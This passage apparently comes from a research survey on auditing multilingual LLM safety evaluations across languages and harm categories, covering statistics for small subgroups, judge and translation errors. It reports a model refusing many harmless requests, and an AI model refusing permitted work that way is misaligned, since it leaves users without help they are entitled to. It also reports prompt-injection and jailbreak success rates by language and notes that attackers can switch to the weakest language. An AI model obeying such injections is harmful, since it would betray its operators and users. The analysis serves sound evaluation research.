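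In the earlier example of real use, Swahili requests about privacy made up 0.5% of conversations. Even if the model responded unsafely to every one of them, the weighted disparity would stay just under 0.5 percentage points, so the model would pass at γ = 0.5%. With a million conversations a day, it would give 5,000 unsafe responses to these requests daily.

The measure can also discourage data collection. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a model that is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007. If the auditor collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the disparity rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014, an arithmetic error), although the model treats the group no worse than before. An auditor could avoid this by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the data, but the standard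 would still be lower for groups that are a small part of the population.

Two alternatives that the paper reviews also have problems. One limits the ratio between any two groups' rates, regardless of group size. In the grid, the worst cell's unsafe rate is 20 times that of any other cell, but its safe rate is 0.61 times theirs, so the result depends on whether the auditor compares unsafe rates or safe rates. The other limits the expected number of people who face a large disparity, which again allows severe treatment of a small group.

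Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether every group gets good enough performance, instead of equal performance. They calculate a range for each group's accuracy m, measured on n people:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

An optimistic auditor certifies the model up to the lowest upper end of any group's range, and a pessimistic auditor up to the lowest lower end. In the grid, both ends come from the Swahili privacy cell, which has a safe rate of 60% and a range of 49% to 71%. The pessimist would certify that the model responds safely at least 49% of the time in every cell. The optimist would certify 71%, because the ranges don't rule it out.

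For safety, a minimum standard makes more sense than equality, because a developer could achieve equality by making the model worse in English. But the formula fails when all of a group's responses are safe. With five safe responses out of five, the range has no width, and the pessimist's version gives a safe rate of 100%. The Wilson interval would give a lower limit of 65% at the same confidence level. The optimist's version can also reward a developer for having little data on a group, because bad treatment is then hard to prove. In tests on 18 datasets, however, both measures tended to improve as the researchers added data, so this incentive did not appear in practice. Himmelreich and colleagues present both measures as illustrations, and their main formulas do not correct for multiple testing.

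### Bounds that hold for every cell at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, deal with multiple testing directly. As Himmelreich and colleagues describe it, they use the bootstrap to bound a model's performance for many subgroups at the same time. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing examples from the existing data with replacement. A basic version for a safety evaluation would work like this:

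1. Draw 5,000 prompts at random from the original 5,000, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every slice, calculate how far the new unsafe rate is from the original one, in standard errors, and record the largest difference.
3. Repeat this many times and find the value c that the largest difference stays below in 95% of the draws.
4. Give every slice a range of c standard errors around its original rate.

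All the ranges are correct at once with about 95% confidence, so the evaluator can pick the worst slice afterwards without invalidating its range. Benjamini-Hochberg and holdout checks help decide whether to report a slice, while these ranges also indicate how bad it could be. The procedure accounts for overlap between slices because it resamples whole prompts.

A Bonferroni correction for the grid's 100 cells shows roughly how wide the confidence intervals are. With 20 unsafe responses out of 50, the Swahili privacy cell has a true rate of at least 19%, which is less than half the measured rate but far above the 2% measured in other cells. For a cell with one unsafe response in 50, the upper bound is about 18%. The evaluator can therefore establish that the Swahili privacy cell has a high unsafe rate, but not that any of the other 99 cells has a low one.

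The basic bootstrap also fails when a cell has no unsafe responses, because resampling safe responses never produces an unsafe one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses a related weakness with two tests, one based on large-sample theory and one that uses Bayesian inference for intersectional groups too small for that theory.

### Borrowing strength from other cells

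Partial pooling gets more out of a small cell by using information from the others. It combines the cell's measured rate with a prediction from the rest of the data:

pooled estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = variance of true rates around the prediction / (that variance + sampling variance)

The weight w is close to 1 for a cell with many prompts and close to 0 for a cell with few. In the earlier grid, true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of two points. With 50 prompts per cell, w is about 0.3, so if the worst cell has a measured rate of 14%, its pooled estimate is 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 8%. That matches the average true rate of such a cell, so pooling corrects for the winner's curse.

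The prediction can also use the cell's attributes. Herlihy and colleagues (2024) do this with a structured regression that estimates a model's performance for intersectional subgroups, including very small ones. *SureMap* (2024), by Khodak and colleagues, sets how strongly to pool by minimising an estimate of the total squared error. It can also combine data from several organisations that evaluate the same model. Item response models, which come from educational testing, similarly pool results across languages.

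Pooling can hide exactly the kind of cell that a slice search is looking for. In the grid with one bad cell, adding the effects of Swahili and of privacy predicts an unsafe rate of 9.2%. The measured rate is 40%, and suppose that is also the true rate. The pooled estimate depends on how large the evaluator expects interactions to be:

| Assumed standard deviation of the interactions | Weight on the cell's own data | Pooled estimate |
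|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% |
| 2 points | 19% | 15% |
| 3.1 points, estimated from the grid | 37% | 21% |
| 10 points | 86% | 36% |

Estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data doesn't solve the problem. The other 99 cells have almost no interactions, so the fitted model gives large interactions a low probability and shrinks the estimate for the real one to about half its true value. This can still minimise the total error over all cells, because shrinkage makes the estimates slightly more accurate in many cells and less accurate in one.

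The measured data can still reveal the mistake. If the true rate were 9.2%, the chance of 20 or more unsafe responses in 50 would be less than one in a hundred million. Herlihy and colleagues test their regression's fit for a similar reason, since a poor fit can show that separate attributes do not explain the harm. An evaluator should therefore check for cells that the prediction fits badly before trusting the pooled estimates. With only five prompts in the cell and two unsafe responses, the misfit would be much less clear, and pooling would leave almost no sign of the problem.

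### Who decides that a response is unsafe?

Attributes can also describe the people who label a model's responses, not just the people a system classifies or the prompts a model receives. In the DICES dataset, many people from different backgrounds rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 252 people's ratings of 1,340 conversations.

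One study used Bayesian multilevel models, which apply partial pooling to groups of raters. Pooling helps because crossing two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, for example, would give 30 cells with an average of only eight raters each. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The degree of harm in a conversation affected the ratings of every ethnic group, but especially those of Indigenous and South Asian raters. The effect of education also differed for Indigenous raters.

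Giving each response a single label hides these differences. Suppose 20% of the 80 raters in one group call a response unsafe, as do 70% of the 20 raters in another. Only 30 of the 100 raters call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". If raters split this way on many responses about one topic, the evaluation will show no error slice there, although most members of the smaller group would see one.

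More skilled raters would correct the errors of a judge model that misreads Swahili, but they would not resolve this kind of disagreement, because the groups may apply different standards to a response they all understand. An evaluator who treats every disagreement as noise in effect chooses the largest group's standard without saying so. The evaluator can instead report the unsafe rate separately for each rater group, or decide openly whose standard applies to which product.

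### Which groups count?

The court in *DeGraffenreid* worried that recognising Black women as a class would let protected groups multiply by "permutation and combination". Combining attributes does produce many groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 in Europe from three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, without including age. But Crenshaw points out that courts did not apply the objection evenly. A white man who claims reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, yet she found no case in which a court rejected such a claim for that reason.

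Kearns and colleagues recognize that an auditor cannot protect every possible group, since one of those groups is the people the classifier gets wrong. They therefore fix a collection of groups in advance, defined by simple rules over protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include any sufficiently large group that a limited computation could identify from the available data, even if it is unrelated to any protected attribute.

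They illustrate the limit with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them, as predicted. The mayor might complain that the forecast was unfair to the two sunny days, but nobody could have told them apart from the rainy ones beforehand. A set that can be identified only from the outcome therefore gives no grounds for complaint.

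These conditions exclude groups that are only collections of errors, but they do not settle whether all the remaining groups have the same moral claim. People who write long messages without punctuation might form a coherent error slice, but they share no history of exclusion. Himmelreich and colleagues do not argue for or against the moral claim of such groups. Their objection to weighting groups by size assumes that some small groups are disadvantaged, which is a reason to care about Hungarian Roma but not about every small group.

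In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) rejects the usual statistical approach to intersectional fairness. She argues that it studies how attributes such as race and gender cross, when intersectionality is mainly about how oppressions such as racism and sexism cross. The approach also forces auditors either to keep dividing groups into smaller ones or to stop at an arbitrary point. In her view, fairness also depends on matters other than how outcomes are distributed, so equal rates across groups would not be enough.

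Crenshaw's text supports part of this criticism. She writes that adding Black women to an existing framework cannot solve the problem, because the framework has to change. In *DeGraffenreid*, a table of layoffs by race and gender would have shown the pattern but not its cause, which was a seniority rule applied after years of not hiring Black women. Such tables are still useful, but Kong's objection means that an auditor who finds a bad cell still has to find out why it is bad and who has the power to change it.

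Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the "reference class problem". *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) connects this problem to algorithmic fairness and concludes that group averages, although statistical fictions, still bear on what it takes to treat a person fairly. For a Swahili speaker with a question about privacy, the grid gives rates of 2.4%, 5.8% and 40%, none of which is that person's own risk. The 40% rate is still the most useful of the three because it takes both language and topic into account and rests on enough prompts to rule out chance.

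### Prompts instead of people

The statistical side of this work applies to safety evaluations almost unchanged. Failures can cancel out across languages and harm categories as they do across race and gender, and estimates for small cells are just as uncertain. But evaluators can add data to a small cell, for example by writing another 500 Swahili prompts about privacy, whereas Moore could not increase the number of Black women at Hughes Helicopters. Pooling and wide bounds are therefore mainly useful for choosing where to collect more data, unless the cell needs scarce experts to write prompts or label responses.

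The moral case for intersectional auditing applies less well to safety evaluations, because a cell of prompts is not a group of people with a claim to equal treatment. Nobody is wronged merely because a model fails more often on fraud than on privacy. A developer may reasonably demand a much lower unsafe rate for requests about biological weapons than for requests about petty theft, since the possible harm is much greater. The moral case is stronger for differences between languages, because language is closely tied to who the users are. If a model gives dangerous medical advice more often in Swahili, the people at risk are mostly Swahili speakers.

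When a model helps with a deliberately harmful request, the victim is often someone other than the user. If a user gets help with stalking a partner, for example, the partner is harmed and the user gets what they asked for. Counting failures by the user's group would then not show which groups are harmed. Needless refusal is the closest match to ordinary fairness auditing, because a model that refuses harmless requests more often in one language directly disadvantages the users who asked.

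Size weighting is also riskier for safety than for fairness. An attacker can translate a request into whichever language the model handles worst, whereas a person usually cannot join another demographic group to get a better result from a classifier. A cell with 0.5% of ordinary traffic could attract a much larger share of harmful requests once attackers learned of its weakness. Past traffic is therefore a reasonable guide to how many ordinary users a slice affects, but not to how much damage it could allow.

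## What have searches across language and harm category found?

Researchers have tested real models on parts of the grid of languages and harm categories. They ran the same prompts in several languages and compared the results directly, without the search algorithms described earlier. They found large weaknesses, some in unexpected places. But a high failure rate in one cell can come from the model, the translation, the judge or chance, and telling these apart takes extra checks.

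### Ten languages and five harm categories

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and published the results as "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which was which. The tests took place around the start of 2025, so both models are now old.

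The full set had 699 prompts per language: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Cantonese and Farsi had only part of the set, with 48 privacy prompts and no jailbreaks. People who knew each language labelled the responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

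On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language in which it was tested. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks.

The Japanese team measured how often prompt injections succeeded. These are jailbreaks that try to override the model's earlier instructions, for example to make it reveal a password.

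| | Success rate in Japanese | Success rate in English |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 63.7% | 26.3% |
| Model 2 | 33% | 23% |

With 251 prompts in each language, the gap for Model 1 is about nine standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The gap for Model 2 is about 2.5 standard errors. That would be convincing for a single comparison planned in advance, but not for one of the 45 possible across nine languages and five categories.

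The Korean team compared the Korean and English versions of each prompt. In 127 cases, the injection succeeded in only one language, Korean in 98 and English in 29. If the languages were equally vulnerable and the cases independent, the probability of such an uneven split would be less than one in a hundred million.

The Japanese result is an interaction, because Model 1 was worse in Japanese in some categories but not all. On 48 privacy prompts, the judge model accepted 91.7% of its responses in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt. The pattern was milder in French, where both models were within about one point of their English results overall but 8 to 10 points worse on the injections.

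The jailbreak prompts used 16 techniques, and the technique mattered far more than the language. In French, the models resisted more than 90% of attempts to slip in a disguised forbidden word, but only 20% of attempts to manipulate the output format. However, there were only 251 prompts, or about 16 for each technique. The exercise also put the system's instructions and the attack in a single message, and a product that keeps them separate might resist more of the attacks.

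### Is the English privacy gap real?

Vij and colleagues were surprised to find weak cells in English. On privacy prompts, Model A's acceptability rate in English was about 8 points below its rate in the best other language, and Model B's was about 14 points below.

Even if the true error rate is the same in ten languages, the measured rates will differ by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that, with a true rate of 10%, the average gap between the best and worst language is 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 6.5 with 200.

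The next table applies the same idea to the privacy prompts. It assumes one run of 148 prompts in all ten languages, and true acceptability rates of 85% for Model A and 74% for Model B in every language. These rates are close to the models' overall averages. It also assumes that English had the lowest rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | 8 points | 14 points |
| Average gap by chance | 9.0 points | 11.1 points |
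| Probability of a gap at least as large as the reported one | 65% | 16% |
| The same, if the correlation between languages is 0.5 | 16% | 0.4% |

The third row is calculated as if each language's results were independent. But the prompts are translations of each other, and a prompt that is difficult in one language tends to be difficult in the others. This shared difficulty cancels out when languages are compared, so chance produces smaller differences between them, as the last row shows. If someone had suspected English beforehand, the probabilities in the third row would be 14% and 2%, but nobody seems to have predicted this result.

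Model A's gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Model B's is harder to attribute to chance, although privacy was one of five categories in which a surprising result could have appeared. If the comparison included Cantonese and Farsi, their smaller samples also make a large gap by chance more likely.

Because the same 148 prompts were available in most languages, an evaluator with the raw data could do better than rely on these assumptions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends a permutation test on the gap between the best and worst rates. With translated prompts, the evaluator should shuffle results only among the language versions of the same prompt, which keeps its difficulty fixed. The study warns against a bootstrap range around the gap. The gap can never be negative, so the range never includes zero, even if all languages are equal.

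A gap too large to be chance could still come from differences between the annotators. Different annotators worked on different languages, so strict English annotators would lower the English rate for both models, and the agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation. The Telugu annotator describes a case in which a model asked for more details about a named schoolgirl so that it could help find her exam results. The English annotator marked this as unacceptable because the model should have refused outright.

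The French team also found that both models did better in French than in English on part of the privacy set, by 6 to 8 points. That part had 36 prompts, so the difference is two or three prompts. Having bilingual annotators relabel the responses in both languages would take little work and would show whether the labelling standard differed between them.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

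A failure rate for a cell can't show whether the model is weak, the prompts are hard or the language causes trouble. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these with an item response model, the approach from educational testing mentioned in the discussion of pooling. In a school test, such a model estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe response:

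probability of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Depends on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | how safe the model is in general |
| δ | model and language | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is in English |
| γ | language | how much harder the language makes prompts in general |
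| τ | prompt and language | how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a model has θ = 3 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95%. In Swahili, with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.3, it is σ(2.4), or 92%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. The unsafe rate is then 40% in Swahili, compared with 5% in English, and most of the difference comes from τ, which is specific to this prompt in Swahili.

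The terms add up before the conversion to a probability, which changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose the unsafe rate is 5% for ordinary English prompts, 10% for ordinary Swahili prompts and 10% for English privacy prompts. Adding the two five-point increases to the 5% baseline, as in the earlier grid, predicts 15% for Swahili privacy prompts, while adding on the item response scale predicts 19%. A measured rate of 19% would therefore be a four-point interaction by the first method and no interaction by the second. Evaluators who report a small interaction have to say which scale they used.

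The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore pick 40 prompts that behave most similarly across languages and keep τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they use a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most values are near zero but a few may be large. This prior suits a search for rare bad combinations better than the ordinary partial pooling in the last section, which shrank the estimate for the one bad cell along with the rest.

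Choosing those 40 prompts is the weakest step. In simulations with a realistic mix of gaps, 2.5% of the chosen prompts behaved differently across languages when a tenth of all prompts did, and 27% when half did. In the worst case, where half the prompts had a gap and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random.

### Is English usually the safest language?

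Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They ran every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting responses, about 1.9 million in total. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations.

The 22 configurations that were least safe in English are not 22 separate examples, because the 61 configurations are 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings. At the standard setting, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so the safety ranking of its languages depends on a small number of prompts.

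The researchers repeated the test once on a second dataset, XSafety. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53. Eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on the first dataset, while eight Grok configurations that had shown it there no longer did. Configurations are evidently often least safe in English, but which models this affects depends partly on the prompts.

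In other recent tests, models were safer in English on average. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models in five languages and found unsafe rates of 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the others. The open model Voxtral reached 28% in Spanish and French, 15 points above its English rate. Spanish and French have plenty of training data, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' scores on English prompts with their scores on all four of its languages together. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. English makes up a quarter of the combined set, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49, and the gap between English and those languages is about 16 points rather than 12. DeepSeek R1's score rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets.

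### Gaps that belong to prompts

The item response model has no term for harm category, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the categories with the largest language gaps among the prompts with the highest τ. Theft, property crime and weapons were prominent, while discrimination had smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models connect physical concepts across languages less reliably than abstract ones.

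MultiJail's 18 harm categories average 17 or 18 prompts each per language, so a few theft prompts with a very high τ can put theft at the top of the list even if τ is normal for the rest. An evaluator who reports "theft in Javanese" as an error slice should check whether the failures are spread over most of its prompts or concentrated in two or three.

Large gaps were most common in the two languages with the least training data. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the prompts not used as fixed points were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%.

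The list of worst prompts also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, two lists of the 100 prompts with the highest gaps shared about 55 prompts on average. That is far more than chance, but an evaluator who investigated one list would miss many prompts on the other. The harm categories varied less, with theft, weapons, fraud, substance abuse and child abuse staying near the top.

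The researchers tested whether τ helps predict new results by hiding a fifth of the data and having several methods predict it. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Prediction based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| The language's average rate | 0.531 |
| The item response model without τ | 0.888 |
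| The average rate for that prompt in that language | 0.896 |
| The full item response model | 0.940 |

Language alone was almost useless for prediction. Adding τ raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.940, so the gaps contain real information. But a simple average for each prompt in each language, regardless of which model is answering, already reached 0.896. With a whole family of models held out, this average did better than the item response model (0.863 compared with 0.834).

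The item response model was more useful when a whole language was hidden, still reaching an AUC of 0.875 while the methods that relied on language averages fell to chance. It had no data on how the hidden language affected any prompt, so it must have relied mainly on how safe each model was and how hard each prompt was in the other languages. Most of what determines a safe response in these data therefore carries over from one language to another. None of the comparisons tested whether crossing language with harm category, rather than with single prompts, improves the prediction.

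### One factor behind most refusals

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether models are safe in different ways. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why results on different prompts rise and fall together. On MultiJail, the first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second. A model that refused prompts about one type of harm generally refused prompts about the others too.

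This limits what a search over harm categories can reveal about how models differ. If a single factor explained everything, a model's results on fraud would be enough to predict its results on weapons, apart from differences in difficulty that affect all models. A search across categories and languages would then mostly find the same weak cells for every model.

Those cells could still matter even if factor analysis found only one factor. Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, so a weakness that they all share does not appear as a separate factor. If every model were much less safe on weapons prompts in Javanese, the models could still rank in the same order there as everywhere else, and the evaluator would see one factor despite a serious problem for Javanese speakers.

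The evidence for a single factor is also weaker on XSafety, where the first factor was only 3.3 times as large as the second, just above the researchers' minimum of 3. Grok may account for part of the result on MultiJail, because its unsafe rate reached 28.1%, while no other model family exceeded 11.8%. One factor also cannot explain why Claude Mythos Preview, which was safe overall, did so badly on controlled substances.

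### When the judge is wrong

In the joint exercise, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Not all of these disagreements concern safety, because the annotators also recorded whether the model had refused. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, and most of their disagreement was about refusals.

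The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two. It compared the labels for 400 responses from each model on four of the harm categories.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Share of unacceptable responses the judge missed | 49% | 63% |

The judge's only errors were accepting responses that the annotators had marked unacceptable, so its labels would give Model 1 an unsafe rate of 10% instead of 20%. This is close to the earlier example, where missing half the unsafe responses sharply reduced recall. The true agreement could be even lower, because the annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked.

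Disagreements most often came from responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. The judge often accepted these because of the warning. Other errors were specific to a language. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only at the start of a response, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. It also accepted an English story about a man named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version in which the man had an Afghan name. In Swahili, the judge marked some acceptable responses as unsafe, the opposite of its error in Japanese.

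A stronger judge may not solve the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested three guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, on hateful statements without slurs or other obvious words. The larger version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of them in English and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin script. In nine of the 11 languages, it was much better than a version less than a tenth its size at telling hateful statements from harmless ones that looked similar, but it was barely better in Arabic or Latin-script Hindi. The researchers used these models outside their intended task of checking requests to a chatbot.

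If a judge had those two error rates and the tested model gave unsafe responses 20% of the time in both languages, the measured unsafe rate would be about 18% for English and 5% for romanised Hindi. A search would then return English as the error slice.

The choice of judge can also change the measured unsafe rate even when the judge agrees closely with human evaluators. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with the two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 responses. Yet replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses among the 100 largest prompt-by-language gaps, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The researchers regard the overall link between gaps and disagreement as negligible, but an evaluator who reads only the largest gaps has good reason to check those labels first,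 since the disagreement rate there is nearly double.

### When the translation is wrong

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In MultiJail, one translation of "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and drugging someone's drink became stealing it. If a model answers the harmless question, a judge that uses the original category may count the helpful response as a failure. Zhang and colleagues found six such severe errors among the 50 largest gaps they examined, compared with about two expected by chance.

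Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations that the dataset's creators had described as native. They found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and 66 more to have noticeable problems, or 11% in all. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, so the errors have little effect on the averages. They have a large effect on the extreme cases that a slice search looks for. In a cell with 17 prompts, one mistranslated prompt can change the unsafe rate by almost six points.

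A translation can also be accurate and still change the request. In the joint exercise, the Malay version of a prompt about forging someone's handwriting used "menyalin", an ordinary word for copying. In MultiJail, native speakers examined 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations, and judged that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening there. They found no such explanation for the other 18.

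A model may not reply in the language of the prompt. In the joint exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered Telugu prompts in English more than 75% of the time. A cell labelled "Telugu" can therefore consist mostly of English responses. Recording the response language as a separate attribute would let an evaluator compare it with the prompt language.

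### Safe because the model did not understand

A model that misreads a harmful request usually gives a harmless answer. The Telugu annotator in the joint exercise noted that many responses were labeled "harmless" because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In one, the model answered a question about a person's parentage with an incoherent account of a film star. Poor comprehension can therefore make the model look safe on a combination of language and harm category where it is weak, and make English look worse by comparison.

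*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension directly by having four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters summarise, in English, the harmful goal of a prompt. The models identified 99.2% of the goals in English prompts but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four languages with less training data. The rate of harmful responses was also lower in those languages, at 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. Without the comprehension test, the models would appear safer in the four languages.

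The problem was much smaller in larger models. Among the harmless responses of models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, refusals were the largest group in every language, at 55% to 81%. For commercial models, the share was 66% to 92%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' check on Grok, where only 2.2% of responses showed incomprehension and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. After this correction, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than the languages with little training data, so incomprehension does not explain the English result.

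*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that the multilingual model Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly, although its training explicitly included the language. Gemini 2.0 Flash had both high comprehension and low attack success in all three languages tested. The paper advises evaluators to publish a comprehension rate beside every safety rate.

Some tests now give these responses their own category. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mix languages. A test with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would give it a safety score of 96%, but it refused only 66% of the prompts, and most of the remaining responses were confused. *RedVox* uses the label "safe by accident", which applied to 9.9% of the responses from GPT-realtime2, the safest speech model in the test.

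A model can also look safe by refusing nearly everything. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate close to zero but refused many harmless requests in every language. In an October 2026 study of 79 languages, nine of ten models changed rank when the researchers conditioned the failure rates differently.

An evaluator can reduce these errors by sorting responses into four groups: harmful, refused, harmless but on topic, and confused. This distinguishes two languages that have the same unsafe rate when one has 80% refusals and the other has 80% confused responses. In the second language, the next version of the model may give more harmful responses because it understands the language better, even if its safety training has not changed.

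### What developers and benchmarks publish

Published evaluations often report results by language and by harm category separately. Anthropic does this in its figures for Claude Mythos Preview, discussed earlier, and *How I Aligned Your Model* does it in separate tables. Many of the paper's harm subcategories contain between one and five distinct harmful requests. Translating five requests into dozens of languages produces many prompts but doesn't increase the number of distinct requests tested.

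Breaking results down by language also reveals little about local circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the same output can carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another. The correct label can also depend on the place. The Cantonese annotator in the joint exercise judged responses by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt asking a model to reproduce the poem without permission no longer tested for copyright violation.

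Subgroup failures are hardest to see when the overall score is near the maximum. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each score 1.00 on 2,680 prompts. If each response counts as either 0 or 1, rounding could hide up to 13 unsafe responses per model. These would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but if all 13 were in one cell of 50 prompts, the failure rate in that cell would be 26%.

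Separate breakdowns by language and harm category can also make a large gap look ordinary, as in the earlier grid. Model 1's injection success rate was 37 points higher in Japanese than in English. Injections made up 36% of the full prompt set in the joint exercise, so this gap alone would raise the overall Japanese failure rate by about 13 points. In an evaluation laid out like Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, with 16 equally large policy areas and seven languages, the same gap would raise the overall failure rate by 2.3 points for Japanese and 5.3 points for injections.
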